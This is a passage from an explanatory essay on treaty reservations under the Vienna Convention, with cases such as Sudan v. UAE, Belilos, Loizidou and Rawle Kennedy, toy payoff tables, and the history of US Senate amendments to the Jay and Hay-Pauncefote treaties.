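The safeguard of reciprocity depends on the two sides valuing the term about equally. Suppose instead that the Reserver has a huge fishing fleet and the other state only a few boats. The Reserver still loses 3 by being inspected, but gains only 1 from inspecting the other state's boats. The other state loses 1 and gains 5. The boarding term is then worth −2 to the Reserver and 4 to the other state. A reservation changes both values to 0, so the Reserver gains 2, the other state loses 4, and their combined gain falls by 2. Reciprocity doesn't deter the reservation, because the Reserver is better off without the term even though it gives up its own right to inspect. Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi argue in *The Hidden Bias of the Vienna Convention on the International Law of Treaties* (2008) that the rules look neutral but favour reserving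 states when the parties differ in this way.

The reservation may still be worthwhile. If the rest of the treaty is worth less than 2 to the Reserver, it would stay out without the reservation, and the treaty's catch limits would not bind the largest fleet in the region. If the rest is worth more than 2, the Reserver would have joined anyway, and the others have given up the boarding term for nothing. They often cannot tell which is the case, since a state that would have joined anyway has reason to claim otherwise. Edward Swaine's *Reserving* (2006) partly defends reservations on the ground that other states can learn from them which commitments a government expects to honour. They would learn less if the government had to ratify the whole treaty and then quietly ignored one article.

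Reciprocity also applies only to the excluded term. When Dev, in the shared house, strikes out his duty to clean, the rule would release his three housemates from cleaning for him. Dev loses nothing by this, because Anna already did no cleaning and the other two cannot clean a bathroom for everyone except him. He also keeps the larger room, since that is a separate term.

Many treaty duties do not depend on other states' performance. For example, no state would answer a reservation to the Genocide Convention by claiming a matching freedom to commit genocide. But Article IX lets one state sue another at the International Court of Justice, and a state that excludes it cannot use it to sue either. Losing that right matters to a state that might want to bring a case, but very little to one that expects only to be sued.

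### When one clause can come out

Protecting a trade requires knowing which terms belong to it. The closest thing to a legal definition of a separable term is in a part of the Vienna Convention that deals with escaping from treaties already in force. A state may have a ground for doing so, such as an error of fact or fraud by the other side. Normally it has to use that ground against the whole treaty. Under Article 44(3), if the ground concerns only certain clauses, the state can use it against those clauses alone, provided that three conditions hold:

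1. The clauses are separable from the rest "with regard to their application", meaning that the remaining terms can still operate without them.
2. Accepting those clauses was not an essential basis of the other side's consent to the treaty as a whole. The treaty may make this apparent, or the state can establish it in some other way.
3. Continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust.

The furniture bargain can serve as a test case if the two businesses stand in for states. Suppose the maker agreed to exclusive sales because of an excusable mistake of fact and now wants to remove that clause. The other three terms still work without it, since the shop can pay in advance, share the van and return unsold chairs whether or not the maker sells elsewhere. The shop's gain falls from 11 to 4, so it would probably still have signed, though it would have asked for something more. It is therefore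 open to argument whether exclusive sales were an "essential basis" of the shop's consent, and whether it is fair to hold the shop to full payment in advance. The answer would be easier if the shop had made the mistake and tried to remove payment in advance. The maker would be left at −1, so that clause was plainly essential to the maker's consent, and the shop could challenge only the whole agreement.

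An outsider could check only the first condition by reading the text. The second depends on why the other side agreed, which the text may not show, so the drafters allowed a state to prove it by other means.

Article 44 does not govern reservations. The test for a reservation, under Article 19, is whether it damages the core of the treaty, whereas the test under Article 44(3) is whether the clause was essential to another party's consent. Anna's bedroom is not part of the core of an agreement about running a shared house, yet the cleaning was her only reason for taking the small one. A reservation can therefore pass the Article 19 test and still remove what another state received in exchange for its concessions.

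### Excluding the linked terms too

Some governments have worked out their own remedy in a dispute over the Vienna Convention itself. Part V of that convention lists the grounds for invalidating, ending or suspending a treaty. It includes Articles 53 and 64, which make a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. Several governments feared that others would use these grounds as excuses. Article 66 addresses that fear by letting any party to a dispute over Articles 53 or 64 take it to the International Court of Justice, and any party to a dispute over the rest of Part V start a conciliation procedure. Germany later described these procedures as the basis on which the conference had accepted elements of Part V.

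Syria joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and excluded its conciliation procedure. Tunisia joined in 1971 and refused to go to the International Court of Justice unless all parties to a dispute consented. The Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam and others later made reservations about Article 66. Each state kept the grounds for getting out of treaties but rejected some or all of the supervision that went with them. Reciprocity did little to deter this, because a state that dislikes being taken to court does not much mind losing the power to take others there.

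Other states reacted in different ways, according to the statements collected by the United Nations. New Zealand refused to have the Convention in force with Syria at all, while Germany objected to Vietnam's reservation but let the treaty apply. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden took a middle position. They kept the Convention in force with the reserving states, but without the procedure those states had rejected or the terms in Part V that it was meant to enforce. Under the Dutch objection, for example, Articles 53 and 64 do not apply between the Netherlands and Tunisia, which had rejected only the Court's role, and the terms covered by conciliation do not apply between the Netherlands and Syria. Iceland joined on 25 September 2025 with a declaration taking the same position towards any state that has made or makes such a reservation.

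Suppose a fifth state in the fishing treaty, the Linker, agreed to open its ports only because it would be allowed to inspect the boats that use them. Port access is worth 4 to the Reserver and −2 to the Linker, whose harbours get crowded. Boarding is worth −2 to the Reserver and 4 to the Linker, as before.

| Between the Reserver and the Linker | Reserver | Linker |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding and ports both apply | 2 | 2 |
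| The Reserver excludes boarding | 4 | −2 |
| The Linker then excludes ports as well | 0 | 0 |

If the Linker can only accept the reservation or make a simple objection, the Reserver gains 2 by excluding boarding. If the Linker can also withdraw port access, the Reserver loses 2 by excluding boarding, so it would do better not to make the reservation. The threat to withdraw access is believable because carrying it out improves the Linker's position from −2 to 0. Withdrawing access also leaves the catch limits in force, which the Refuser's approach would not.

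Articles 20 and 21 do not provide for this kind of objection, since they deal only with the terms to which the reservation relates. The International Law Commission worked on reservations from 1993 to 2011 and produced non-binding guidelines, having agreed early on to leave the Vienna articles unchanged. The Centre for International Law reprinted the guidelines as *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). Guideline 3.4.2 permits an objecting state to exclude terms that the reservation does not touch, if those terms have a sufficient link with the ones it affects and the objection does not defeat the treaty's object and purpose between the two states. The reserving state can respond within twelve months by refusing to have the treaty in force with the objector.

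The link requirement prevents an objecting state from using another state's reservation as an excuse to drop whatever it dislikes. If the reservation concerned boarding, for example, the objecting state could withdraw port access, but it could hardly drop the catch limits unless it showed that they were also connected to boarding.

An objection, however, protects only the state that makes it, and that state has to notice the link and object within the year. It works only if the objecting state has something to withhold. For Article 66 its practical effect is doubtful because, as the Dutch government noted, states remain bound by any rule in Part V that is also customary international law. And if both sides carry out their threats, each gets nothing from the boarding and port terms, which would otherwise have given each of them 2.

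The Commission also addressed whether a state may make such a reservation in the first place. Guideline 3.1.5.6 covers treaties that contain many interdependent rights and obligations. To judge whether a reservation is compatible with the object and purpose of such a treaty, states should consider that interdependence, how important the term is to the treaty's general tenor, and how much the reservation affects the treaty. A reservation that stops inspectors from boarding at night would probably pass this test, but one that excludes every inspection might not if the other states had opened their ports in return. The 1951 opinion had largely left trades between terms out of the object-and-purpose test, and the guideline brings them in. But it sets no threshold, and in most cases each government still weighs these factors for itself.

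Perhaps for that reason, the Commission also encouraged what its rapporteur Alain Pellet called the "reservations dialogue". States concerned about a reservation ask the reserving state for its reasons and explain their objections, and that state may then narrow or withdraw the reservation. This reopens a small part of the negotiation after the text has closed.

### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

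Reservations to the Genocide Convention's court clause, Article IX, came before the Court again in 2025. On 5 March Sudan brought a case against the United Arab Emirates, accusing it of violating the Convention by supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that was attacking the Masalit people of West Darfur. Sudan also asked for provisional measures, which are urgent orders that apply while a case is pending. Article IX was Sudan's only basis for bringing the case. The Emirates had made a reservation to that article when it joined the Convention in 2005, and no state, including Sudan, had objected.

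Sudan argued that the Emirates' reservation might not cover claims about a state's responsibility for genocide, because it copied the wording of Article IX but left out the phrase about that responsibility. Failing that, Sudan argued that the reservation was incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose. On this view, Article IX is part of the Convention's core because it recognises that states can be responsible for genocide and gives the Court the job of hearing such claims. Sudan added that its own earlier silence could not make an invalid reservation valid.

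The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments two months later in its order, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2025). It held that a reservation about disputes over the "interpretation, application or fulfilment" of the Convention already covers disputes about responsibility, since Article IX introduces these with the word "including". It also held that the reservation was valid because it concerned only a method of settling disputes and left the duties about genocide untouched. The Court had given effect to similar reservations in cases that Yugoslavia brought against Spain and the United States in 1999 and in one that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. It noted that nobody had objected, but based its conclusion on the reservation's compatibility with the Convention. It refused the measures by fourteen votes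 to two and removed the case from its list by nine to seven.

An objection in 2005 would not have helped Sudan, because the Vienna rules only let an objecting state withhold treaty terms or treaty relations. Assuming that the reservation was valid, a simple objection would still have left Article IX out of force between the two states. Refusing treaty relations would have removed the rest of the Convention as well. An objection excluding linked terms would have released the Emirates from some of its duties towards Sudan, when Sudan wanted to hold the Emirates to them.

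Six of the seven judges who voted against removing the case wrote a joint opinion, Bhandari, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*. They objected that the Court had ended the case after hearings in which each side had two hours to address every aspect of the request. They did not claim that Sudan was right about the reservation, and said they differed on how strong its arguments were. The Court had removed a case for manifest lack of jurisdiction only twice before, both times in 1999, when Yugoslavia had offered no argument about the reservations. In the Rwandan case, the Court refused urgent measures in 2002 but kept the case, and ruled on the reservation in 2006 after full argument. Even then, five judges wrote that it was "not self-evident" that a reservation to Article IX was compatible with the Convention, and asked the Court to revisit the question. One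 of the five, Bruno Simma, was also one of the six in the Sudanese case, where he sat as the judge chosen by Sudan.

The two sides disagree partly about whether the court clause, Article IX, was ever separable from the rest of the Convention. The commentator Becker has pointed out that many states joined the Convention early on with reservations to Article IX, and has suggested that the Convention made going to the Court optional. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025), a blog post written while the case was pending, replies that the practice of making such reservations does not settle whether they are lawful, which also depends on Article IX's place in the Convention's overall purpose. State practice is mixed. Sudan told the Court that twelve states had withdrawn their reservations to Article IX and that others had objected to such reservations.

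The Court's distinction between duties and the means of enforcing them resembles the first condition in Article 44(3). The Convention's other articles can operate without Article IX, in the sense that a state can obey them whether or not anyone can sue it. They may protect people less well without it, however, and the four dissenters of 1951 raised a similar concern when they asked whether the purpose of repressing genocide included the enforcement articles. The Court ended its order by recalling that states must comply with the Convention whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Emirates therefore still owes Sudan every other duty in the treaty, but Sudan cannot use the treaty to bring it before the Court.

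## Human rights treaties: when the exclusion is struck down

The Emirates' reservation was valid, so the Court did not have to decide what would have followed if it had been invalid. The Emirates might have been bound by the whole Genocide Convention including Article IX, bound by the Convention without that article, or not a party at all. The Vienna rules do not clearly settle which outcome applies. Most of the answers come from the courts and committees that supervise human rights treaties, which attract many reservations and few effective objections.

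### Promises to a state's own residents

In a human rights treaty, a state mostly promises other states that it will treat its own residents in a certain way. Suppose the four housemates also each promise, on the same page, to phone their own parents on Sundays. If Dev crosses out that line, Anna loses nothing she made a concession to get. Dev's parents lose their weekly call, but they did not sign the page and have no way to object.

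The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) shows how often states use this freedom. The official record, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women*, lists 189 parties. According to the Swedish Gender Equality Agency's *The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*, around 60 countries have made reservations, more than to any other core UN human rights treaty. Most of the reservations concern Article 16, on marriage and family life.

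The reservations vary widely in how much they exclude. Argentina rejected only the clause that sends disputes between parties to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Australia announced that it could not yet introduce paid maternity leave throughout the country. Algeria will apply Article 2, the basic duty to end discrimination, only if this does not conflict with the Algerian Family Code. Readers can tell from Australia's statement which benefit women might lack, but to understand Algeria's they have to look up the Family Code, which the Algerian authorities can later change.

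CEDAW prohibits reservations that are incompatible with its object and purpose, but other governments have little reason to enforce the limit. Algeria's reservation does not harm Sweden, for example. Reciprocity is as weak a deterrent here as it is under the Genocide Convention.

### The United States and the Covenant

The United States signed CEDAW in 1980 but has never ratified it. In 1992 it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that covers matters such as fair trials, free speech and torture, but with five reservations. One kept the right to execute people for crimes committed before age 18, which Article 6 forbids. Another accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only to the extent that the US Constitution already banned it. A third protected American free speech law from Article 20, which requires states to prohibit war propaganda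 and certain kinds of hate speech. The government also declared that the Covenant's main articles were not "self-executing", so people could not rely on them directly in American courts.

Most of these exclusions kept existing American law unchanged. Whether that makes them objectionable depends partly on what the law already guaranteed. If a country's courts already protect free speech well, it makes little difference that its government cannot be sued over free speech under a treaty. But American law allowed the juvenile death penalty, which the treaty prohibited. The US Supreme Court ended that practice in 2005 on constitutional grounds, without the treaty requiring it.

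Eleven European states objected to some of the American reservations, but none refused to have the Covenant in force with the United States. If the ordinary effect of an objection applied, the clauses on the death penalty would lapse between, for example, France and the United States. Pellet, the International Law Commission's rapporteur, considers it untenable to argue that this released the Europeans from their own duties (in a footnote to his chapter *Reservations to treaties and the integrity of human rights*). The European states certainly did not intend that, and their objections expressed disapproval without changing anyone's obligations very much.

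### Belilos and Loizidou

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, took a different approach in 1988. The police board of Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration. She complained that no independent court had been able to review the facts in full, as Article 6 of the Convention requires. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made when it ratified the Convention in 1974, which interpreted the article as guaranteeing only that courts had ultimate control over official decisions.

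In *Belilos c/Suisse* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated this declaration as a reservation, although Switzerland had called it an interpretation. The Court found that it failed two requirements of the Convention, which bans reservations "of a general character" and requires a brief statement of the law that a state wants to protect. It defined a general reservation as one worded too vaguely or broadly to determine its exact meaning and scope. Algeria's reservation about its Family Code would have trouble passing that test.

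After striking out the declaration, the judges applied Article 6 to Switzerland in full. Lawyers call this severance, which means treating an invalid reservation as void while holding the state to the whole treaty. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned, briefly, that Switzerland was bound by the Convention, and regarded itself as bound, whether or not the declaration was valid. The Swiss government had also accepted that the judges could rule on the declaration. Belilos is therefore fairly weak authority for imposing a term on a state that insists it would never have joined if bound by that term. Even so, a proposal in the upper house of the Swiss parliament to leave the Convention failed by only one vote.

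Turkey resisted more strongly in *Loizidou v. Turkey*, decided in 1995. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted individual complaints and the judges' jurisdiction only for events on Turkish territory, and argued that if this restriction was invalid, its whole acceptance was void. The judges struck out the restriction and kept the acceptance in force. They reasoned that Turkey must have known the restriction might be invalid, because other states had accepted the system without such limits, and had therefore risked being held to an unrestricted acceptance.

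This argument gives more weight to what a state could have expected than to what it says it wanted. It is easier to defend where the parties have accepted a court's powers than where no institution can give a binding ruling. Turkey stayed in the Convention system and paid Loizidou compensation, though only after several years.

### General Comment 24 and the replies

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, extended severance beyond Europe. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) reported that 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made a total of 150 reservations. The Committee accepted that reservations might encourage states to join, but worried about sweeping ones that left a state with no duty to change any of its laws.

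The Committee argued that human rights treaties "are not a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations", since they give rights to individuals. States have therefore often seen no legal interest in objecting to one another's reservations, so their silence is not reliable evidence that they consider a reservation acceptable. The Committee concluded that it had to judge for itself whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant's object and purpose, partly because it could not otherwise know which duties to examine when a state reported to it. It added that an unacceptable reservation would normally be severable, so that the Covenant would bind the state "without benefit of the reservation".

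Three governments replied critically in 1995. In its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995), the United States described its reservations as "integral parts of its consent to be bound" and said that a finding that one of them was ineffective could nullify its whole ratification. It added that neither outcome open to an objecting state under the Vienna rules binds the reserving state to the article it refused.

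The United Kingdom agreed about consent in its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, but concluded that a state with a fundamentally incompatible reservation is not a party until it withdraws that reservation. It also argued that if severance is appropriate in some cases, it has to remove the articles concerned along with the reservation. Finally, it disputed that human rights treaties involve no exchange of obligations between the parties, since governments do invoke the Covenant against one another over the treatment of individuals, and Article 41 provides for complaints by one state against another.

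The practical argument from the United States and Britain was that a government may be unable to obtain its parliament's approval if it cannot assure members that a reservation will hold, and that a state that has already ratified might leave. France shared these concerns in its *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995). It too based its objection to severance on consent, and concluded that a state whose reservation fails cannot be a party.

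Suppose the rest of a treaty is worth 5 to a government, perhaps in reputation or because it believes in the treaty's aims, and one article costs it either 2 or 8. The government makes a reservation to that article, which then turns out to be invalid. The outcomes for the government are:

| Consequence of the invalid reservation | Article costs 2 | Article costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The state is bound without the article | 5 | 5 |
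| The state is not a party | 0 | 0 |
| Severance: the state is bound by everything | 3 | −3 |

The first row shows the British version of severance, which gives the state everything it asked for, so finding the reservation invalid achieves nothing. The rule in the second row excludes a government that would have accepted the whole treaty at a cost of 2, and its residents lose the other articles too. Severance is best for those residents when the article costs 2. When it costs 8, severance binds the government to a treaty it would have refused, and the government will want to leave. But, as in the fishing treaty, governments in both positions have reason to call their reservation essential, so a court that believed them would never sever anything.

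The parties' reactions might be a better guide than their letters. In 1995 the Committee stated that the American reservations on the juvenile death penalty and on cruel treatment were, in its view, incompatible with the Covenant. The United States has remained a party without withdrawing them, while the Committee regards them as invalid. Since the Committee's general comments are not legally binding, neither side has had to act on its theory.

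### Trinidad and Tobago leaves

Trinidad and Tobago did act on it, over the Covenant's Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that lets individuals complain to the Committee. The country was a party to the Protocol and still had the death penalty. In 1993 its highest court of appeal, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, had held in a Jamaican case that an execution more than five years after sentence was likely to be inhuman punishment. Time spent waiting for an international committee counted towards the five years, so a complaint could stop an execution even if the Human Rights Committee later rejected the complaint.

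In March 1998 the government asked for an assurance that the Committee would finish such cases within eight months, but the Committee's officers could not give one. On 26 May the government withdrew from the Protocol and rejoined the same day, with a reservation barring complaints from prisoners under sentence of death about their prosecution, detention, trial, conviction, sentence or execution. This got around the rule that a state must make its reservations when it joins. Germany later objected that leaving and immediately rejoining might set a bad precedent, according to the treaty records collected in *Trinidad and Tobago*.

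Rawle Kennedy complained in December 1998 after being sentenced to death for murder. According to the prosecution, he had held a gun during a robbery while another man beat the victim. Among other things, Kennedy alleged that the police had tortured him and that the mandatory death sentence took no account of his lesser role. The government replied that the reservation barred his complaint.

In *Rawle Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago* (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee decided that it could consider Kennedy's complaint despite the state's reservation. The majority held that a state may not single out one group of people for less protection than everyone else, so the reservation was incompatible with the Protocol's object and purpose. It did not explain why Trinidad and Tobago would still be bound by the Protocol if its reservation was invalid.

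Four members, Ando, Bhagwati, Klein and Kretzmer, dissented. They argued that a state free to reject the whole complaints procedure should also be free to accept it for some situations, since "All or nothing is not a reasonable maxim in human rights law." They saw an objective reason for treating condemned prisoners differently, because only in their cases could filing a complaint stop the sentence from being carried out, whatever the complaint's merits. But they did not think the reservation was well drafted, because it blocked complaints even from prisoners who had already been waiting for more than five years, as Kennedy apparently had.

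They also answered the question the majority had left open. General Comment 24 had called severance the "normal" consequence, which allows for exceptions. Trinidad and Tobago had left the Protocol and rejoined it solely to add the reservation, so its consent plainly depended on the reservation. If the reservation was invalid, the state was not a party, and Kennedy's complaint would still be inadmissible.

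On 27 March 2000 the government again gave notice that it was leaving the Protocol, this time without rejoining, and its withdrawal took effect three months later. Kennedy's case continued because he had filed it earlier. By the time the UN Human Rights Committee (2002) gave its final views, the state had commuted his sentence to 75 years in prison.

The ruling therefore got Kennedy a hearing, but after the withdrawal nobody could bring a new case to the Committee. Under the reservation, a Trinidadian who was not on death row could have complained about police violence or an unfair trial. The Covenant still bound the government, but as with the Emirates and Article IX, one means of enforcing it was gone. The majority was arguably still right, because if the Committee had accepted the manoeuvre, other governments could have used it to exclude whichever complainants they found most inconvenient.

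### The 2011 presumption

When the International Law Commission took up severance, governments were divided. Pellet reports that two groups of roughly equal size commented in 2010. Both agreed that the reserving state's intention was decisive, but they disagreed on whether to presume that it meant to stay in. The compromise is guideline 4.5.3 of the Commission's 2011 guide. Guideline 4.5.1 first makes an invalid reservation void, and this does not depend on whether other states objected. Under 4.5.3, the state's position is then as follows:

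- Whether the state is a party depends on whether it intended to be bound without the reservation.
- The presumption is that it did, unless it has said otherwise or its contrary intention is established in some other way.
- The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation.
- If a monitoring body finds the reservation invalid, a state that does not want to be bound should say so within twelve months.

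A human rights working group had proposed a stronger presumption in 2006, which a state could rebut only if its contrary intention was "incontrovertibly established". Pellet thought this went too far. The adopted version lets the reserving state decide, but a state that refuses the article must leave the treaty. In the table above, a government that would lose 2 by accepting the article will stay, despite what it said beforehand, because it would lose 3 by leaving. A government that would lose 8 by accepting it will leave. The choice shows whether accepting the article is worse for a government than leaving, which the letters could not show.

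In Kennedy's case, the guideline seems to support the dissenters, because the government showed its intention about as clearly as a state can when it left and rejoined on the same day to add a reservation. The Swiss declaration is a simple case in the other direction.

The guideline could give states a way out of the Covenant, which, unlike the Optional Protocol, has no withdrawal clause. A government that wanted to leave could rely on the invalidity of its own reservation, even years after joining. The twelve-month period would not prevent this, because the guideline only recommends that a state state its position within that time.

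The rule applies to every kind of treaty, including those based on exchange, where severance can also restore the original trade. Suppose a judge could sever the furniture maker's deletion of the returns term. The maker would go back to 7 and the shop to 11, as their agents had agreed, and the maker would probably stay in the deal because 7 is better than nothing. No objection under the Vienna rules restores the shop's side of the trade.

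But the maker has also risked very little. It gets 11 if nobody challenges the strike-out, and if a judge severs the strike-out, it gets the 7 it would have had anyway. Severance therefore repairs a broken trade well but does little to discourage attempts to break one. Under the British view, a maker whose strike-out failed would be out of the agreement until it withdrew the strike-out, which gives it more reason to be careful at the start.

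### Wide membership or empty promises

Supporters of reservations regard them as a concession needed for wide membership. The American government argued that a primary purpose of the Covenant was to secure the widest possible adherence, which called for fairly liberal rules on reservations. The British government pointed out that even a state whose reservation rules out any change to its laws accepts supervision of the rights those laws already guarantee.

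Critics reply that a state can get credit for joining a treaty while promising almost nothing. In Inter Press Service's *U.N. Women's Treaty Weakened by Slew of Reservations* (2009), Yasmeen Hassan of the women's rights group Equality Now argues that broad reservations to CEDAW "nullify" many countries' commitment to equality. She also sees a benefit, because those countries still have to report on the situation of women, which gives campaigners a chance to press for change. That benefit would disappear if a state excluded the reporting duty, and General Comment 24 treats such a reservation as incompatible with the Covenant.

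In *Qualified Ratification* (2007), Eric Neumayer statistically compared the parties to the main UN human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies attached more reservations and similar statements than other states did. This suggests that reservations are not mainly a device for insincere governments. Democracies probably make more of them because a government with independent courts expects to have to keep its promises, so it reads them more carefully.

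Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky studied individual provisions of ten human rights treaties in *Reserving Rights* (2020) and found that states were more likely to exclude those that imposed strong and precise obligations. This too suggests that governments treat the obligations as real. But the provisions that would do the most for residents are also the ones a state is most likely to exclude. Both studies describe patterns in the reservations that states made, and an authoritarian state may have made few reservations because its government did not expect anyone to enforce the treaty.

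Neither pattern shows that reservations bring in members, because nobody can observe what a reserving state would have done if the treaty had forbidden reservations. If around 60 of CEDAW's 189 parties have reservations, the freedom to make them can explain at most about a third of the membership, leaving aside states that have since withdrawn theirs. The true share is probably much smaller. For example, Argentina is unlikely to have stayed out over the clause on disputes, which the treaty lets states exclude anyway. Similarly, 81 of the Covenant's 127 parties in 1994 had joined without reservations.

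Some human rights treaties ban reservations altogether. The European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, which gives inspectors access to places of detention, is one of them, and every member of the Council of Europe has joined it. But those states were under strong pressure to join, and the Convention creates a system of visits without adding new rights, so the ban was easier to accept. The Covenant's second protocol, which abolishes the death penalty, permits a single reservation, for the most serious military crimes in wartime. Its negotiators decided in advance which exclusion they would accept, much as the dissenters of 1951 had recommended.

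States can also narrow their reservations after joining a treaty. IWRAW Asia Pacific, a women's rights organisation, says states are meant to treat reservations as temporary while they remove the obstacles in their own law. Bahrain joined CEDAW in 2002 but completely excluded the paragraph on women's freedom of movement and choice of residence. Under a decree its parliament approved in 2016, it accepts the paragraph except where this would breach Islamic Sharia. Bahrain describes the new wording as narrower, and formally it is, but how much Bahraini women have gained depends on how the authorities interpret Sharia.

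## Ratifiers who want one part changed: the US Senate, Denmark and the Netherlands

Trinidad and Tobago could change its terms under the Optional Protocol without stopping other countries from using the Protocol. A party to a treaty between two states cannot do this. The demand for a change usually comes from a parliament or an electorate, since the government itself negotiated the text.

### An offer, whatever its name

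Guideline 1.6.1 of the 2011 Guide to Practice, reprinted by the Centre for International Law, applies when a state has initialled or signed a two-party treaty and, before it enters into force, makes a statement to get the other side to modify the text. Such a statement "does not constitute a reservation", whatever the state calls it. The guideline does not classify the statement further, but in a draft commentary on the rule, the International Law Commission (1999) described it as a proposal to amend the treaty or an offer to renegotiate it, which the other state has to accept before the treaty can enter into force.

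The Commission reasons that accepting a reservation to a treaty with many parties leaves the wording unchanged, whereas accepting a change to a two-party treaty rewrites the text for both sides. This is because a two-party treaty has no other parties for whom the old wording could still apply.

The Commission asked governments whether they made such "reservations", and of those that replied only the United States said yes. One study it cites found that between 1795 and 1990 the US Senate attached conditions, some of them only interpretations, to 115 two-party treaties, about 15 per cent of those the country joined. Senators mostly called the conditions amendments in the nineteenth century and reservations after 1945, but a State Department lawyer concluded in 1921 that the two had the same effect whenever they changed the substance of the terms.

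The American habit comes from the Constitution. The president negotiates treaties but can ratify them only if two thirds of the senators voting approve, and many senators may belong to the other party. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so it seldom signs a treaty that its own side will not support. Britain told the Commission that if Parliament ever refused to pass the laws a treaty required, the government would try to renegotiate.

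### The Jay Treaty

John Jay, the American chief justice, signed a treaty with Britain in November 1794 that reduced the danger of war and secured a British promise to dismantle forts in the Northwest Territories. Article XII disappointed even Jay's supporters. It opened the British West Indies only to American ships of seventy tons or less, as Mount Vernon's *Jay Treaty* notes. In return, the United States had to stop its ships from carrying sugar, coffee, cotton and certain other goods to any foreign port.

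Senator Aaron Burr proposed that the president renegotiate the Jay Treaty, but lost by 20 votes to 10. On 24 June 1795 the Senate approved the treaty by 20 votes to 10, exactly the two thirds it needed, on condition that the United States and Britain suspend the part of Article XII about the West Indian trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Approves the 1795 Jay Treaty* calls the conditional approval a novel and perhaps presumptuous step, because governments then thought themselves bound by what an envoy had signed unless he had strayed materially from his instructions. In 1789 Jay had likewise told the senators that they had to approve a consular convention with France, although he expected it to bring more inconvenience than benefit, and they approved it unanimously, according to Hayden (1920), *The Senate and Treaties, 1789-1817*.

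Britain accepted the change and ratified in October 1795. Republican senators wanted the amended treaty to come back for another vote, which would have given them a second chance to defeat it, but President Washington decided this was unnecessary. The State Department later explained, in a dispute with Spain over a different treaty, that when the Senate writes an amendment, it consents in advance to the treaty with that amendment. A ratifier that specifies the exact change it wants can therefore avoid a second round of approval. Burr's motion would have left the new terms to the negotiators, and the Senate would have had to vote on the result.

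Britain lost little by agreeing. Article XII gave each side a benefit and a burden, and the Senate had removed both together. The British lost the limits on American shipping but no longer had to admit American ships to their islands. The senators got rid of terms they disliked but did not get the secure access to the islands that the merchants wanted. They recommended further talks on access, but Britain had no duty to offer anything.

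The House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, but it could also have stopped this one by refusing the money needed to carry it out. It approved the funds in April 1796 by only 51 votes to 48, according to the Library of Congress' *Jay's Treaty*.

### The boundary convention of 1803

On 12 May 1803 the American minister in London, Rufus King, signed a convention with Britain to settle disputed parts of the border with Canada. Article V drew the north-western border from the Lake of the Woods to the nearest source of the Mississippi. Twelve days earlier, other American envoys in Paris had signed the treaty to buy Louisiana from France. Nobody knew exactly how far north Louisiana reached, and senators feared that Article V would cut off part of the new territory.

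On 9 February 1804, a motion to keep Article V failed by 9 votes to 20, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The Senate then approved the convention without it. A letter to the negotiator, reproduced by Monticello, complained that the Senate had done this even though he had followed his instructions and President Jefferson had already told Congress that both sides were satisfied.

This time Britain refused. The foreign secretary, Lord Harrowby, told James Monroe, King's successor, that ratifying treaties with exceptions was a new and unauthorised practice, and Monroe pointed to the Jay Treaty as a precedent. Hayden also says the British rejected the principle that the United States could ratify with amendments. The International Law Commission's claim that states dealing with the United States "have never raised any objections of principle" to the practice seems too strong, at least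 for 1804.

Harrowby's objection suggests why a state might refuse a change it could live with. The shop in the furniture bargain could accept losing the returns clause because it was making a single deal. If it expected to sign ten more contracts with the same maker, accepting the first strike-out would encourage more, and the shop might do better to lose one deal and protect the terms of the rest. Britain had accepted an American change in 1795 and faced another in 1804.

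The refusal meant that the Senate avoided Article V but lost the rest of the convention, including a commission to settle the north-eastern border. The two countries agreed on the 49th parallel in the west in 1818, but did not settle the border of Maine until 1842. The dispute over Article V may not explain the whole delay, because a later commission on the Maine border ended in disagreement, and the one planned in 1803 might have done so too.

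### The canal treaties of 1900 and 1901

Under the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could build a canal across Central America under its exclusive control. In February 1900 the American secretary of state, John Hay, and the British ambassador, Lord Pauncefote, signed a convention that let the United States build one alone. The canal was to be neutral, unfortified and open on equal terms to ships of all nations.

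The Senate approved the convention on 20 December 1900 with three amendments, which ended the 1850 treaty outright, allowed the United States to fortify the canal and removed an article inviting other powers to join (Infoplease, *Hay-Pauncefote Treaties*). Britain refused them in March 1901. The Spectator (1901) thought the British had easily won the argument, since the Senate had asked for many concessions and offered none, but doubted that winning it was worth much. According to Hansard (1901), the British government told the House of Commons that the time for ratification had run out and that it would consider any American proposals in a friendly way.

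By 18 November Hay and Pauncefote had signed a new treaty, and the Senate approved it in December. It expressly replaced the treaty of 1850, left out the ban on fortifications and did not invite other powers to join, so the Senate obtained the substance of all three amendments. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hay-Pauncefote Treaty* calls this a compromise in which British ships received equal access in exchange. But the 1900 text had already promised equal access, so Britain gained little that was new.

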